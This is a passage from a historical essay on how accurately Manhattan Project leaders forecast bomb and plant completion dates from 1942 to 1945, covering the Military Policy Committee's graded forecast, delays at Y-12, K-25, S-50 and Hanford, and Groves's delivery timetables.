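Bush and Conant put the recommendations into a report dated 13 June, which Vice-President Henry Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall approved before it went to Roosevelt on 17 June. They set out an $85 million plan that, according to Reed, included a centrifuge plant, a pilot diffusion plant, an electromagnetic plant, a heavy-water plant, a pile and more research. They predicted a bomb by early 1944.

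Smyth's long paraphrase of this report gives no forecast date, only the judgement that full-scale plants could probably start soon enough to matter in the war, given adequate funds and priorities. But Smyth paraphrased only two of the report's four parts and left out the programme chiefs' recommendations, where one would expect to find dates. The chiefs' main estimate in May had been July 1944, with the beginning of 1944 as a possibility. If the June date came from the May meeting, the President received the optimistic end of the range. Using July 1944 as the June report's forecast would cut the slip to 13 months and the duration ratio to about 1.54, still a large error for a two-year forecast.

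Roosevelt approved the plan with "OK" and his initials, and the date does not seem to have troubled him. Hershberg writes that Roosevelt's one key question was whether Bush had the money.

Reed suggests that a second note of approval, which gives no year and which historians usually date to 19 January 1942, may also be from June, because the handwritten month could be either "Jan" or "Jun". He does not think the evidence settles the question. A later date would make the MAUD Committee's forecast slightly more accurate, but 29 months from June 1942 would still end in November 1944, eight months before the uranium was ready.

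### The graded forecast of December 1942

The next schedule came from the Military Policy Committee. Groves, who would build the plants, drafted the forecast of when they would produce bombs. According to Gosling, he prepared the draft for Bush to send to the President, and the S-1 Executive Committee went over it on 9 December. After some changes, Bush signed it for the Military Policy Committee on 15 December and wrote his covering letter to Roosevelt the next day.

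In the section on timing in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, the committee first wrote that it could not predict when production would reach one bomb a month. It then offered what it called a fair picture of the possibilities, provided that construction of the full-scale pile and diffusion plants began immediately with the highest priorities:

- before 1 June 1944, there was a chance, "though an extremely small one";
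- before 1 January 1945, there was "a somewhat better chance";
- before or during the first half of 1945, there was "a good chance".

This forecast was much better than any of the earlier ones. The phrases for its three chances have no fixed numerical values, but their order is clear. Because the chances are cumulative, a reader can roughly estimate the committee's median date. If production was unlikely before January and likely by the end of June, the most probable time was the first half of 1945.

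The committee's forecast was weak because it went no further than the end of June 1945. The committee saw a good chance of success by then but did not indicate how late the bomb might be otherwise. The first bomb fell on Japan 37 days after the end of June. The committee discussed a long delay only in case the project did not get the highest priorities. It found the date impossible to predict in that case and warned that the delays might leave no wartime reason to continue.

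Anyone who read only the summary at the front, or only Bush's letter, would have formed a different impression.

| Where the forecast appeared | Event | Date | Strength of the claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the report | Production reaches one bomb a month | by the end of June 1945 | "a good chance" | July or August 1945 |
| Summary | Bomb production starts | end of 1944 or beginning of 1945 | "best estimates" | July or August 1945 |
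| Letter to Roosevelt | Enough material for six bombs | first half of 1945 | the schedule "contemplates" it | about September 1945, on the production plan |

The summary was more hopeful than the body. It centred the forecast on New Year 1945, but the body gave production before New Year only a somewhat better chance than one it had called extremely small. The two can be reconciled, since production could start before it reached one bomb a month, and "beginning of 1945" might include the spring. But someone who read only the summary would probably have remembered the New Year date without knowing that the committee doubted it.

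The letter to Roosevelt gave a later date than the summary but forecast a larger output by then, with enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945. At one bomb a month, production would have had to begin in January, which the committee thought unlikely. The engineers who had just reviewed the plants wanted each of the two main methods to be capable of about one bomb a month, so both together could make six in about three months. Production could then have started as late as the beginning of April, but only if two untried industries reached full output at the same time. By the end of June 1945 the project had perhaps enough plutonium for one bomb and not yet enough uranium for another.

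All three versions kept the condition about priorities, but the letter and the summary left out the graded chances. The omission is understandable, since Bush was writing to ask for those priorities, and a list of chances that began with an extremely small one would have helped his case less. Gosling, summarising the same papers long afterwards, wrote that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 and that earlier delivery was unlikely, which is close to the main text.

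Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. We cannot tell whether he read the time schedule, which came ten pages into the report.

In another, less noticed forecast, the committee expected to learn early in 1944 whether plutonium would really explode, if the government followed its recommendations. It wanted about half a kilogram of the metal to settle the question. The first visible piece of plutonium metal, made in March 1944, weighed 1/25,000 of that amount, and shipments in quantity began more than a year later. For a forecast only about a year ahead, the error was proportionally far larger than that in the forecast of the bomb itself.

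### Why the date moved by about a year

The change is clearest in the forecast for six bombs, which slipped by up to a year in under seven months. In May 1942 the programme chiefs expected the bombs by July 1944. In December Bush expected the material for them during the first half of 1945.

The committee explained that the programme had become much bigger and more expensive, with a total cost of around $400 million, because the size of the bomb and the number of methods had changed since June. It did not directly use these changes to explain the date, though the larger bomb probably did affect it.

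The June estimate was that a bomb needed 5 to 10 kilograms of fissile material. By December the committee believed that a bomb of that size would not explode, and it put the critical amount at about 15 kilograms and the amount needed for an efficient explosion at 25. The estimated energy per kilogram was much the same as before, so if a 10-kilogram bomb was equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, a 25-kilogram one would be equal to 12,500. The committee saw little military advantage in the extra power, because the smaller explosion was already large enough. It wanted one very powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others.

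The committee planned for a diffusion plant that would make a kilogram a day. If each bomb needed 5 to 10 kilograms, the plant could supply one a month while running at a third of its capacity or less. If each needed 25 kilograms, it would have to run at more than 80 per cent of capacity. A new plant usually takes time to reach that level, so the larger bomb delayed the point at which the plant could supply one a month.

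The increase in the estimated bomb size mattered more for a small plant. The committee proposed an electromagnetic plant that would make 100 grams a day. At that rate, making enough uranium for a bomb of the old size would take 50 to 100 days, and for one of the new size 250 days. Gosling notes that Conant supported this method because, if all went well, it might make enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. It was the only method that could supply enriched samples quickly, since a diffusion plant could supply nothing until it was fully working. The larger bomb size made Conant's hope of a bomb in 1944 much less realistic.

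The new figure turned out to be wrong for plutonium. Implosion allowed the Trinity device to use a core of only about 6 kilograms, which was within the June range, but the committee could not have counted on implosion in 1942.

The failure to narrow the methods is a weaker explanation for the date. In June the leaders had hoped to cut the four methods to one, or at most two, within six months. They dropped only the centrifuge, and in the December report the committee judged it unsafe to drop any more. Keeping three methods spread men and materials more thinly, which may have slowed each one, but it also protected the project against choosing the wrong method. Conant had warned in May that dropping any method might cause a serious delay.

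A simpler cause was that six months had passed and nobody had begun to build the main plants. The June forecast allowed about 19 to 22 months of work, and the December summary allowed a little over 24. The forecast date slipped by 9 to 12 months between the two, about six because of the later start and only three to six because the work was expected to take longer.

The handover to the Army and the struggle for priorities accounted for much of the lost time. Conant remembered this part clearly in 1965, although he had forgotten the May meeting. He told Groueff that Colonel James Marshall, the Army's first head of the project, could not get the priorities to build the plants, and that the work was going to bog down. Even after Groves took over in September, Conant wrote to Bush that the position was not as good as they had imagined. The official Ferdinand Eberstadt had warned Groves not to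 misuse the top rating he had obtained. Conant thought nobody could have built the bomb if Groves had not won that fight, which meant giving many other important war projects lower priority.

This partly excuses Bush and Conant's June forecast, which was conditional on adequate funds and priorities. The project lacked the priorities for several months. But counting the same 19 to 22 months from 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, gives a date between July and October 1944. The bomb was ready 10 to 13 months after that, so the unmet condition accounts for about a third of the slip.

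The people making the estimates had changed too. The May figures came from physicists who led research programmes. By December, Groves was writing the draft, and a committee of industrial engineers had reviewed the plants. Conant had also grown more sceptical. In November he received conflicting estimates of how much impurity a plutonium bomb could tolerate, and ordered a review of the Chicago work. When Compton told him that it was a time for faith, he answered that they needed works. Hershberg quotes him warning Compton that people would one day examine the record closely, and that he would hate it to show that "under the enthusiasm of the chase" American scientists had lost their critical judgement. This scepticism probably had some influence on the December forecast, though no document proves it.

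### What Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943

Six months after the graded forecast, Bush met the President again and wrote an account for Conant, dated 24 June 1943. When Roosevelt asked about the schedule, Bush told him that the work was going well, that the date for a bomb had moved back to early January 1945, and that it might still shift in either direction.

Bush oddly presented the new date of early January 1945 as a delay. His December letter to Roosevelt had given the first half of 1945, so early January was, if anything, slightly sooner. It was later only than the early 1944 date given the previous summer, or than some more hopeful date the two men had discussed in between.

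The date Bush chose was also close to 1 January 1945, and in December the committee had rated the chance of production before then as only somewhat better than extremely small. Good progress in the first half of 1943 might have justified more confidence, and a first bomb could come earlier than production at one a month. Still, Bush gave Roosevelt a single date in conversation, near the optimistic end of the range, and warned that it could move either way. The first bomb was dropped seven months after that date.

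## Completion dates for the plants and the bomb designs

The dates Bush sent to Roosevelt in December 1942 assumed that three untried kinds of factory would work soon after construction ended, and that Los Alamos would by then have a bomb ready for their product. Most of this work ran late, several parts by four months or more, and the laboratory had to abandon one bomb design. Even so, the first bomb was ready only seven months after New Year 1945.

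### What the industrial engineers expected

On 18 November 1942 Groves appointed a committee to check the physicists' plans from a manufacturer's point of view. Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. The other active members were three men from the chemical company DuPont. They had about two weeks to visit the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley.

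The Military Policy Committee copied the conclusions of Lewis and his colleagues, which included no dates, into its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. Lewis and his colleagues assumed that the Army needed 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 of plutonium a month. They gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success, but thought the pile might produce material first, despite its many uncertainties. They saw no practical future for the electromagnetic method unless its performance improved about fivefold, because producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 of Lawrence's separating tanks.

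DuPont had already given Groves a forecast that autumn, when he was trying to persuade the company to build the plutonium plant. According to Gosling, its reluctant managers pointed out that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work. They thought plutonium could be in mass production by 1945 at best, and they rated the chances of that as low.

Plutonium began to reach Los Alamos in quantity in May 1945. If "by 1945" meant by the start of the year, the plant missed DuPont's best case by about four months, which is unsurprising given its low odds. If it meant during 1945, the best case came true. DuPont's managers had a motive for pessimism because they did not want the job, just as Lawrence and Compton had motives for optimism. But the managers also had long experience of building chemical plants, which the physicists lacked.

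The Lewis committee was right that the pile might be quickest, though perhaps by only 12 days. The history pages published by Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, call the committee's figure of 22,000 tanks a huge miscalculation because the project eventually built only 1,152. This seems harsh, since the committee was describing a plant that made a kilogram a day with the tanks of 1942, whereas Y-12 used improved tanks and, by 1945, uranium that other plants had already partly enriched.

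Lawrence thought his latest improvements would yield enough uranium-235 for a bomb by July 1944. It took a year longer than that, or about 1.6 times as long as he had forecast, and his plant needed help from two others.

The committee wanted only a pilot plant of 110 tanks, costing about $10 million, to supply 100 grams of uranium-235 for measurements. Conant persuaded Groves to change this to 100 grams *a day*. The summary that went to the President gave the new output but kept the $10 million cost, with a warning that the plant would probably grow. By the committee's figures, 110 tanks would make about 5 grams a day, so making 100 grams a day would have required about 2,200 tanks and, at the same price per tank, $200 million.

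### Y-12

On 14 January 1943 Groves told the contractors that he wanted the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets with 96 tanks in the gaps between them, running by 1 July, and 500 tanks delivered by the end of the year. The design of the tanks was still changing, and the builders did not break ground until 18 February. Gosling calls the demand little less than shocking. Groves's schedule was probably more a deadline than a forecast, like Compton's timetable of a year earlier, although Groves maintained that the contractors could meet it. The Manhattan District's internal history (1947) gives December 1943 as the scheduled date for the whole original plant.

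The first track was ready for a trial run on 1 November 1943, four months after Groves's date, but the trial failed. Rust and sediment in the oil that cooled the magnets had short-circuited the coils. The magnets also pulled the tanks up to three inches out of place, which strained the vacuum pipes. Groves inspected the track on 15 December and sent the coils back to their manufacturer, which cleaned and rewound them with wider gaps. According to Y-12's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, workers then removed the oil pipes already installed for the next tracks, cleaned off the rust and added filters.

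The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944. Groves had allowed 168 days to get a racetrack working, but it took 366 days to get one that did useful work, 2.18 times as long. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late.

Gosling attributes the trouble to the lack of a pilot plant, which the project's leaders had skipped to save time. This is largely right, but some of what a pilot plant would have shown was already known. In August 1943 engineers testing a single experimental unit at Oak Ridge had found rust and scale in the water pipes that cooled its electrical controls. According to the Manhattan District, they changed the piping in later installations, but nobody seems to have applied the lesson to the oil. Groves also learned that Lawrence had had similar trouble with one of his cyclotrons, and later wrote that the whole episode seemed to him "entirely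 inexcusable".

By the end of February 1944 Y-12 had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent. This contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, a quarter of the daily output planned in December 1942. In September 1943 Groves had already approved an extension that more than doubled the plant, after Oppenheimer warned in July that a bomb might need three times as much material as earlier estimates. The extension's racetracks were rectangular, which made them much simpler to install, and its first building was ready eight months after work on it began. The estimated cost of Y-12 had reached about $301 million by July 1945.

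### K-25 and its barrier

The Lewis committee had most confidence in K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, but it was the last of the three big plants to produce anything. The delay was mainly due to one component, the porous barrier through which the uranium gas had to pass.

The barrier had to be a thin sheet of metal full of holes too small to see under a microscope. The holes had to be even, because gas that rushes through an oversized hole is not separated. The sheet had to withstand handling, pressure and corrosive uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with the slightest moisture to leave a solid that blocks the holes. Columbia University's scientists could make small pieces that met some of these requirements. According to the Manhattan District, K-25 needed 7.5 million square feet (about 700,000 square metres) of barrier, ten times the area that the National Academy's committee had given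 in 1941 for a British-style plant making a kilogram a day.

In November 1942 nickel was the leading candidate for the barrier, but there was serious doubt that anyone could make enough reliable nickel barrier before the end of the war. *The Early Materials Program* (Seidel, Baym and colleagues, 1993) also attributes the trouble to the difficulty of coordinating the Columbia researchers with the engineers of the Kellogg Company, whose subsidiary Kellex was designing the plant. Columbia's barrier was brittle and uneven, and too few of the sheets met the specification. Kellex developed a rival barrier from nickel powder. In January 1944 Groves chose the Kellex version, which meant stripping and re-equipping a factory in Illinois that a contractor had built to make Columbia's.

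By then he had reduced what K-25 had to do. The original plan was for 4,600 stages to enrich uranium to 90 per cent. On 18 August 1943, after a review of costs and completion dates, the project cut the target to 36.6 per cent, left the rest of the enrichment to Y-12, and dropped the upper part of the plant, which was the most troublesome. (Gosling gives the new target as around 50 per cent, but the Army's own figure is more exact.) The finished plant had 2,892 stages and began production in March 1945.

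The December 1942 schedule implied that K-25 would be working before the end of 1944, so the plant was at least two months late when it started in March 1945. That delay understates the failure, because the plant was much less ambitious than the one Roosevelt had approved.

### S-50

In the spring of 1944, with Y-12 and K-25 both in trouble, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about thermal diffusion, a method the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy. Bush and Conant had passed it over in 1942 because they thought it would take too long. Abelson was building a 100-column plant in Philadelphia. The plant could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer suggested that even this would help Y-12.

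Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a version with 2,142 columns at Oak Ridge. Gosling dates the start of the 90 days to 27 September, but the Nuclear Museum's *S-50 Plant* puts the approval in late June, and 27 June is almost certainly right, because the first columns were running by the middle of September. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* gives a construction time of 69 days. The building work therefore met Groves's deadline, but leaks kept the output small all winter, and the full set of columns was not working until March 1945, about six months after the deadline. The group that Groves had sent to look at Abelson's plant made a better forecast, that one at Oak Ridge could be in operation by early 1945.

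### The poisoned pile at Hanford

In October 1942 Groves gave the Chicago physicists a week to settle on a design for the production pile, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none. Compton then planned a pile cooled by helium gas, to be operating by March 1944. DuPont switched from helium to water cooling in February 1943, partly because it feared that the helium compressors would be late. Work on the first pile's water plant began on 27 August 1943, and work on the pile itself began in February 1944. Nichols (1944), the colonel who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, was still recommending on 21 January 1944 that somebody decide on the desired construction schedule for Hanford.

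The first pile started on 26 September 1944, at least six months after Compton's date. Its power began to fall within hours of reaching a substantial level, although the operators kept withdrawing the control rods, and within a day the pile had stopped. The next day it restarted by itself and then lost power again.

John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, and Fermi traced the cause to xenon. Some fragments of split uranium become iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in about seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons far more readily than anything else in a pile. It goes away either by decaying, with half of it gone in about nine hours, or by absorbing a neutron and turning into a harmless form. Leaving aside the small amount that fission makes directly, the quantity of xenon X changes at the rate

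dX/dt = aI − bX − sfX

Here I is the quantity of iodine, a and b are the decay rates of iodine and xenon, s measures how readily xenon absorbs neutrons, and f is the flow of neutrons through the pile. The quantity of iodine depends on the pile's power. Fermi's first pile, at half a watt, made far too little xenon to notice. The Hanford pile made enough within hours to stop the chain reaction. After that, no new iodine formed, the xenon gradually decayed, and the reaction could start again.

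Loading more uranium solved the problem by supplying extra neutrons to replace those the xenon absorbed. This was possible only because DuPont's engineers had given the pile 2,004 channels for uranium instead of the roughly 1,500 in the physicists' design. A pile with 1,500 channels would have needed major rebuilding. The engineers had not predicted xenon poisoning, but the company preferred to build in room for error, and Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont engineer who had also served on the Lewis committee, had worried in early 1943 that the water-cooled design had only a one per cent margin in its supply of neutrons.

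The extra uranium was in use by the end of December, about three months after the pile first started. The bomb was probably delayed by less than that, because DuPont did not finish the first two chemical separation buildings, where plutonium would be extracted from the uranium, until December. A shortage of labour and missing blueprints had stopped work on them in the summer of 1943, when only the holes for them had been dug. A pile that worked properly would have built up a stock of irradiated uranium during the autumn, but Hanford could not have processed it until the winter.

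Besides xenon, a shortage of uranium slugs for the pile in the summer of 1944 threatened the start-up. The Manhattan District lists sealing these slugs in metal cans among the main operating problems at Hanford.

### The plutonium gun

Los Alamos at first gave priority to the plutonium gun. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), explains that plutonium needed a faster gun than uranium did, so a gun that worked for plutonium was certain to work for uranium-235. The weapon, called Thin Man, was 17 feet long, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021). The first two guns arrived in March 1944 and passed their firing tests.

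The stray neutrons that ruled out the plutonium gun came from plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 in a pile absorbs another neutron, so longer exposure produces more of it. Seaborg had warned of this, but the earliest samples were made in cyclotrons and had received far fewer neutrons than pile plutonium would. In the spring of 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from the pilot pile at Oak Ridge and found the isotope in it. Plutonium from Hanford would contain much more, and its neutron background would be several hundred times what the gun could tolerate.

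The project could in principle have removed the plutonium-240 with another electromagnetic plant, but building one would have taken many months. On 17 July 1944 Conant, Groves, Oppenheimer, Compton and Fermi met with others in Chicago and stopped work on the plutonium gun. The Trinity test took place 364 days later.

Those 364 days depended on the pilot pile. In December 1942 the S-1 Executive Committee had recommended going straight to full-scale piles. DuPont insisted on a pilot pile at Oak Ridge, although Compton saw no need for one there. Without that pile, Los Alamos might not have discovered the problem until Hanford plutonium arrived in early 1945.

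Earlier work on implosion also mattered. Seth Neddermeyer had been experimenting with it since April 1943, with few staff and little encouragement. That summer the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that a faster implosion would need less plutonium, and less pure plutonium, than anyone had thought. Oppenheimer and Groves expanded the work in the autumn because it promised an earlier bomb, not as insurance against plutonium-240. In February 1944 the Military Policy Committee told the President that there was a fair chance of a first bomb in late autumn 1944 if a method using very little material proved feasible. The forecast was about eight months too early.

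After July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion and the uranium gun. The first tests of the favoured implosion design went so badly that in December Groves and Conant decided to keep all the uranium-235 for the gun. Prospects were much better by late February 1945. The uranium gun's design was frozen, with a usable model due by July, and the laboratory's leaders chose an implosion design and set a target of 4 July for testing it with plutonium. The test took place 12 days late, a duration ratio of about 1.1. The target had been set only four months ahead, when the open questions were mostly about engineering and deliveries.

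### How the overall date survived

| Part | Date set | Planned | Actual | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, first working racetrack | January 1943 | 1 July 1943 | mid-January 1944 | 6½ months |
| Y-12, first four racetracks together | early 1943 | December 1943 | April 1944 | 4 months |
| K-25, production | December 1942 | by the end of 1944 (implied) | March 1945, at lower enrichment | at least 2 months |
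| S-50, whole plant | June 1944 | late September 1944 | March 1945 | about 6 months |
| Hanford, first pile | October 1942 | March 1944 | 26 September 1944 | at least 6 months |
| Plutonium gun | – | – | abandoned 17 July 1944 | – |
| Implosion bomb, if feasible | February 1944 | late autumn 1944 | 16 July 1945 | about 8 months |
| Implosion test | February 1945 | 4 July 1945 | 16 July 1945 | 12 days |
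| Uranium gun, usable model | February 1945 | July 1945 | July 1945 | none |

The total delay was shorter than the sum of these delays because most of them overlapped. The schedule also had some slack. Y-12 was due at the end of 1943 and the bomb about a year later, so a plant four months late still had most of its production time left. Slack does not fully explain why the bomb was not delayed further, however, since Y-12 also produced far less than planned when it ran.

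Running the three enrichment plants in series rescued the uranium bomb. From March 1945 S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 to about 0.89 per cent, K-25 took it to somewhere above 20 per cent, and Y-12 did the final enrichment. S-50's small increase mattered because a Y-12 tank could handle only a limited amount of uranium at a time, so feed with a quarter more uranium-235 gave roughly a quarter more product. Gosling credits Nichols with the complicated feed schedule that got the most out of the combination. By June 1945 the uranium from K-25 was enriched enough to skip Y-12's first stage, and the Army stopped building a large group of chemical buildings meant to serve that stage.

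Having two materials made little difference to the date of the first attack. The two bombs were dropped three days apart, so the attack would have come only a few days later if uranium had failed completely, and on the same day if plutonium had failed. Plutonium greatly shortened the wait for more bombs. For the first bomb it was a backup that the project turned out not to need, though nobody could have known that in December 1944, when the implosion tests were failing.

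The uranium gun also saved time because it did not need a full test. A test would have used up the only bomb's worth of uranium-235 in existence and delayed the uranium bomb by months.

Some of this redundancy was planned, such as the decision in 1942 to pursue both uranium and plutonium. DuPont also deliberately included spare channels at Hanford, though as a general precaution against errors. Both precautions were costly, and many others were never used. Smyth judged that a large part of the research done for the plutonium plant in 1943 and 1944 would never serve its original purpose. In July 1944 the Military Policy Committee approved a 214-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if the implosion test fizzled, but the laboratory carried out the test without it.

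But the arrangement that produced the uranium for Hiroshima was improvised. The planners of 1942 expected either gaseous diffusion or the electromagnetic method to make bomb material by itself, and neither could do so in time. Groves turned K-25 into a supplier for Y-12 only in August 1943, when the barrier was failing. He added S-50 the following summer, which was possible only by luck. The Navy had kept working on thermal diffusion although Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and K-25's nearly finished power station could supply the steam.

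Parallel methods also did not help with shortages that affected all of them. The December 1942 forecast assumed the highest priorities, but according to the Manhattan District, the project's general rating for materials stood at AA-3 from July 1942 and reached AA-1 only on 1 July 1944. Special arrangements did get urgent orders through sooner. Skilled workers were scarce at both Oak Ridge and Hanford.

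In 1942, the existence of several methods was a fairly good reason to expect the programme to survive the failure of one part, but a weaker reason to expect a bomb by any particular date. Gosling writes that every production plant was in difficulty in the summer of 1944, and that only the most optimistic people in the project would have predicted useful bombs by August 1945. Groves could keep adding plants and changing their roles because he was spending $100 million a month. Few other projects could have afforded to overcome so many delays at once.

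## Delivery dates given to the Army, 1944 to 1945

On 7 August 1944, three weeks after the project gave up the plutonium gun, Groves sent General Marshall a revised timetable in a report from the Military Policy Committee. According to Jones, Groves expected five to eleven implosion bombs between March and June 1945 and another twenty to forty by the end of that year. If implosion fell short of expectations, the Army would have only gun-type bombs, with the first ready on 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year.

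The uranium gun-type bomb was ready on Tinian on about 1 August 1945, the date Groves had forecast. No other forecast of a bomb made so far ahead was as accurate. But he had given that date as a fallback, in a report whose main timetable was not met.

### The two timetables of August 1944

Under the main timetable, the first bomb was due in about March 1945. It came five months later, so the wait from the date of the report was about 1.8 times as long as forecast. At the end of June, Marshall had no implosion bombs, although he was due to have at least five.

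In the Department of Energy's slightly different summary of the same report, Groves promised small implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, and was more certain that the gun-type bomb would be ready by 1 August. The two accounts are compatible if Groves thought implosion would be quicker but less certain than the gun.

"Small" referred to the bombs' explosive power. Gosling writes that in the autumn of 1944 the first implosion weapon was expected to yield the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity device released more than twenty times as much energy. The Army got far fewer implosion bombs than Groves had forecast, and got them later, but each was much more powerful than expected.

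The August timetable gave March 1945 as the earliest date for a bomb, later than two previous forecasts. In February the Military Policy Committee had thought there was a fair chance of having one in late autumn 1944. On 19 May Captain William Parsons, the naval officer who ran ordnance work at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves that implosion might "with good breaks" produce a bomb of 1,000 tons or more by the end of the year. The National Security Archive (1944) has put part of the letter online.

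Besides the trouble at the plants, two large questions about the weapon were still open that summer: whether implosion would work, and how much fissile material an effective bomb would need. Jones thinks the second question would decide whether the bomb was ready in time for the war. Later experiments confirmed the laboratory's existing estimate of the critical mass for the uranium gun, and the gun group successfully fired a full-sized tube with uranium-238 in place of uranium-235. In 1942 a larger estimate of the bomb's size had helped to push the forecast back. The estimate for the gun did not rise in this way after August 1944, which is probably one reason its date held.

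Groves gave the Army Air Forces earlier dates than he gave Marshall. He told Colonel Roscoe Wilson, their liaison officer, that January 1945 was the earliest likely date for an implosion bomb and that the gun-type could be ready by June. He wrote in his memoir that he wanted to avoid "any possible unnecessary delay" in using the bomb. A bomber crew could wait for a bomb without much harm, but having a finished bomb and no aircraft to carry it would have wasted the whole effort. Neither bomb was ready by the date he gave, but it would be unfair to judge those dates as his best estimates.

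The precaution was useful. The first modified B-29 bombers arrived in October 1944, only days late, but tests showed they flew poorly. In December Groves had to ask General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Forces, for replacements. The improved aircraft arrived in the spring of 1945, some months before a bomb was ready.

### The forecasts of April 1945

By April 1945 Groves was basing his operations on the gun-type bomb, which had been the fallback. He had given up hope of having an implosion bomb ready in late spring because the laboratory had not yet solved the scientific problems with implosion.

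He set out his dates on 23 April for Stimson, who was about to brief the new President, Harry Truman. In *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945) he made five forecasts:

- The first gun-type bomb should be ready about 1 August, without a full-scale test.
- A second should be ready before the end of the year, with others about every sixty days after that.
- There should be enough material to test an implosion bomb in the United States in the early part of July.
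- A second test, if necessary, could take place by 1 August.
- If scientific progress continued as expected, the Army should be able to drop an implosion bomb every ten days from the latter part of August.

The gun-type bomb was ready by the forecast date. The implosion test, forecast for early July, took place on 16 July, roughly a week late by the usual meaning of "early". That is a small error for a forecast made twelve weeks ahead, before the main shipments of plutonium had arrived. The test succeeded, so a second test was unnecessary.

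Groves expected the first implosion bomb for use in war in the latter part of August, but it fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, at least a week earlier. After being much too hopeful about implosion, he had become too cautious about both the bomb's date and its power. In April he estimated its power at 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT and called the gun-type bomb more powerful. After Trinity he estimated the energy of the test at 21,000 to 24,000 tons.

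The forecast of a second gun-type bomb is harder to score as met or missed, because the project dropped its plan to build one that year. By 30 July, Groves intended to put uranium-235 into implosion bombs, which needed less of it. The war then ended before the second gun-type bomb would have been due.

### Bombs after the first

Once the test had succeeded, the date of the next implosion bomb depended mostly on manufacture and transport. On 23 July George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, cabled him at the Potsdam conference. Harrison expected the first implosion bomb at the Pacific base about 6 August and the second about 24 August (National Security Archive, 1945). The next day Groves used the same dates in his *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945) and gave 1 to 10 August for the gun-type bomb. He also wanted at least three days between the first bombs, whatever their type.

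The dates for the first two bombs were accurate, but they were hardly forecasts in the way the August 1944 one was, because the bombs were almost delivered. By 30 July 1945 the last parts of the gun-type bomb were on Tinian, and the last parts of the first implosion bomb were due to leave San Francisco by air that morning.

Monthly production was much harder to forecast. In his memorandum to Marshall, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (Groves, 1945), Groves expected three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, with a large increase early in 1946. With the three due in August, that made at least 21 to 23 bombs by the end of 1945.

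His earlier forecasts imply the following totals for the same date:

| Forecast made | Bombs by the end of 1945 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1944, main timetable | 25 to 51 | implosion |
| 7 August 1944, fallback | 2 or 3 | gun-type |
| 23 April 1945 | about 16 | about 14 implosion, 2 gun-type |
| 30 July 1945 | at least 21 to 23 | all implosion except the first |

By July, Groves had reversed most of the earlier cut in the number of bombs he expected to deliver, and each bomb was far more powerful than those he had described to Marshall a year before.

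The forecast of seven bombs for December stayed the same for a week, though the reasons for it changed. On 23 July Harrison reported that making more than three a month would require a design change that Groves thought thoroughly sound. On 24 July Groves wrote that only the December figure depended on this change, which was to combine plutonium and uranium-235 in one bomb. On 30 July he told Marshall that he had not made the change, because new designs always brought a risk of difficulties, but he still forecast seven. He may have planned to reach seven another way, since the later schedule included implosion bombs made from uranium-235 alone. But the project had not tested that design either, and Groves expected the first of these bombs to be only about two-thirds as effective as the plutonium bomb.

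He also warned Marshall that faster production at Hanford would create more of the unwanted plutonium isotope, which could set a bomb off too early and weaken the blast. Even if the monthly numbers had been right, some of the bombs might have performed worse than the one tested in New Mexico.

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next implosion bomb should be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August, instead of after 24 August. The project had gained four days in manufacture and expected to ship the last parts from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*, Groves recommended delaying the shipment to give the Japanese government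 time. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, on the website The President and the Bomb, records that Truman told his cabinet on 10 August that the atomic bombing would stop. Japan surrendered on 14 August, before the new date could be tested.

| Made | Event | Forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1944 | 5 to 11 implosion bombs | March to June 1945 | Missed: none by the end of June |
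| 7 August 1944 | 20 to 40 more implosion bombs | end of 1945 | Never tested |
| 7 August 1944 | First gun-type bomb | 1 August 1945 | Met |
| 7 August 1944 | One or two more gun-type bombs | end of 1945 | Never tested; plan changed |
| August 1944, to the Air Forces | First implosion bomb | January 1945 at the earliest | Missed, but given as a precaution |
| August 1944, to the Air Forces | First gun-type bomb | June 1945 | Missed, but given as a precaution |
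| 23 April 1945 | First gun-type bomb | about 1 August | Met |
| 23 April 1945 | Second gun-type bomb | end of 1945 | Never tested; plan changed |
| 23 April 1945 | Implosion test | early July | Missed by about a week |
| 23 April 1945 | Second implosion test, if necessary | 1 August | Never tested; not needed |
| 23 April 1945 | Implosion bombs every ten days | from late August | First one early; rate never tested |
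| 24 July 1945 | First gun-type bomb | 1 to 10 August | Met |
| 23 and 24 July 1945 | First implosion bomb at its base | about 6 August | Met to within three days |
| 23 and 24 July 1945 | Second implosion bomb | about 24 August | Never tested; date brought forward |
| 23, 24 and 30 July 1945 | Three or four bombs a month, rising to seven | September to December | Never tested |
| 10 August 1945 | Second implosion bomb | after 17 or 18 August | Never tested |

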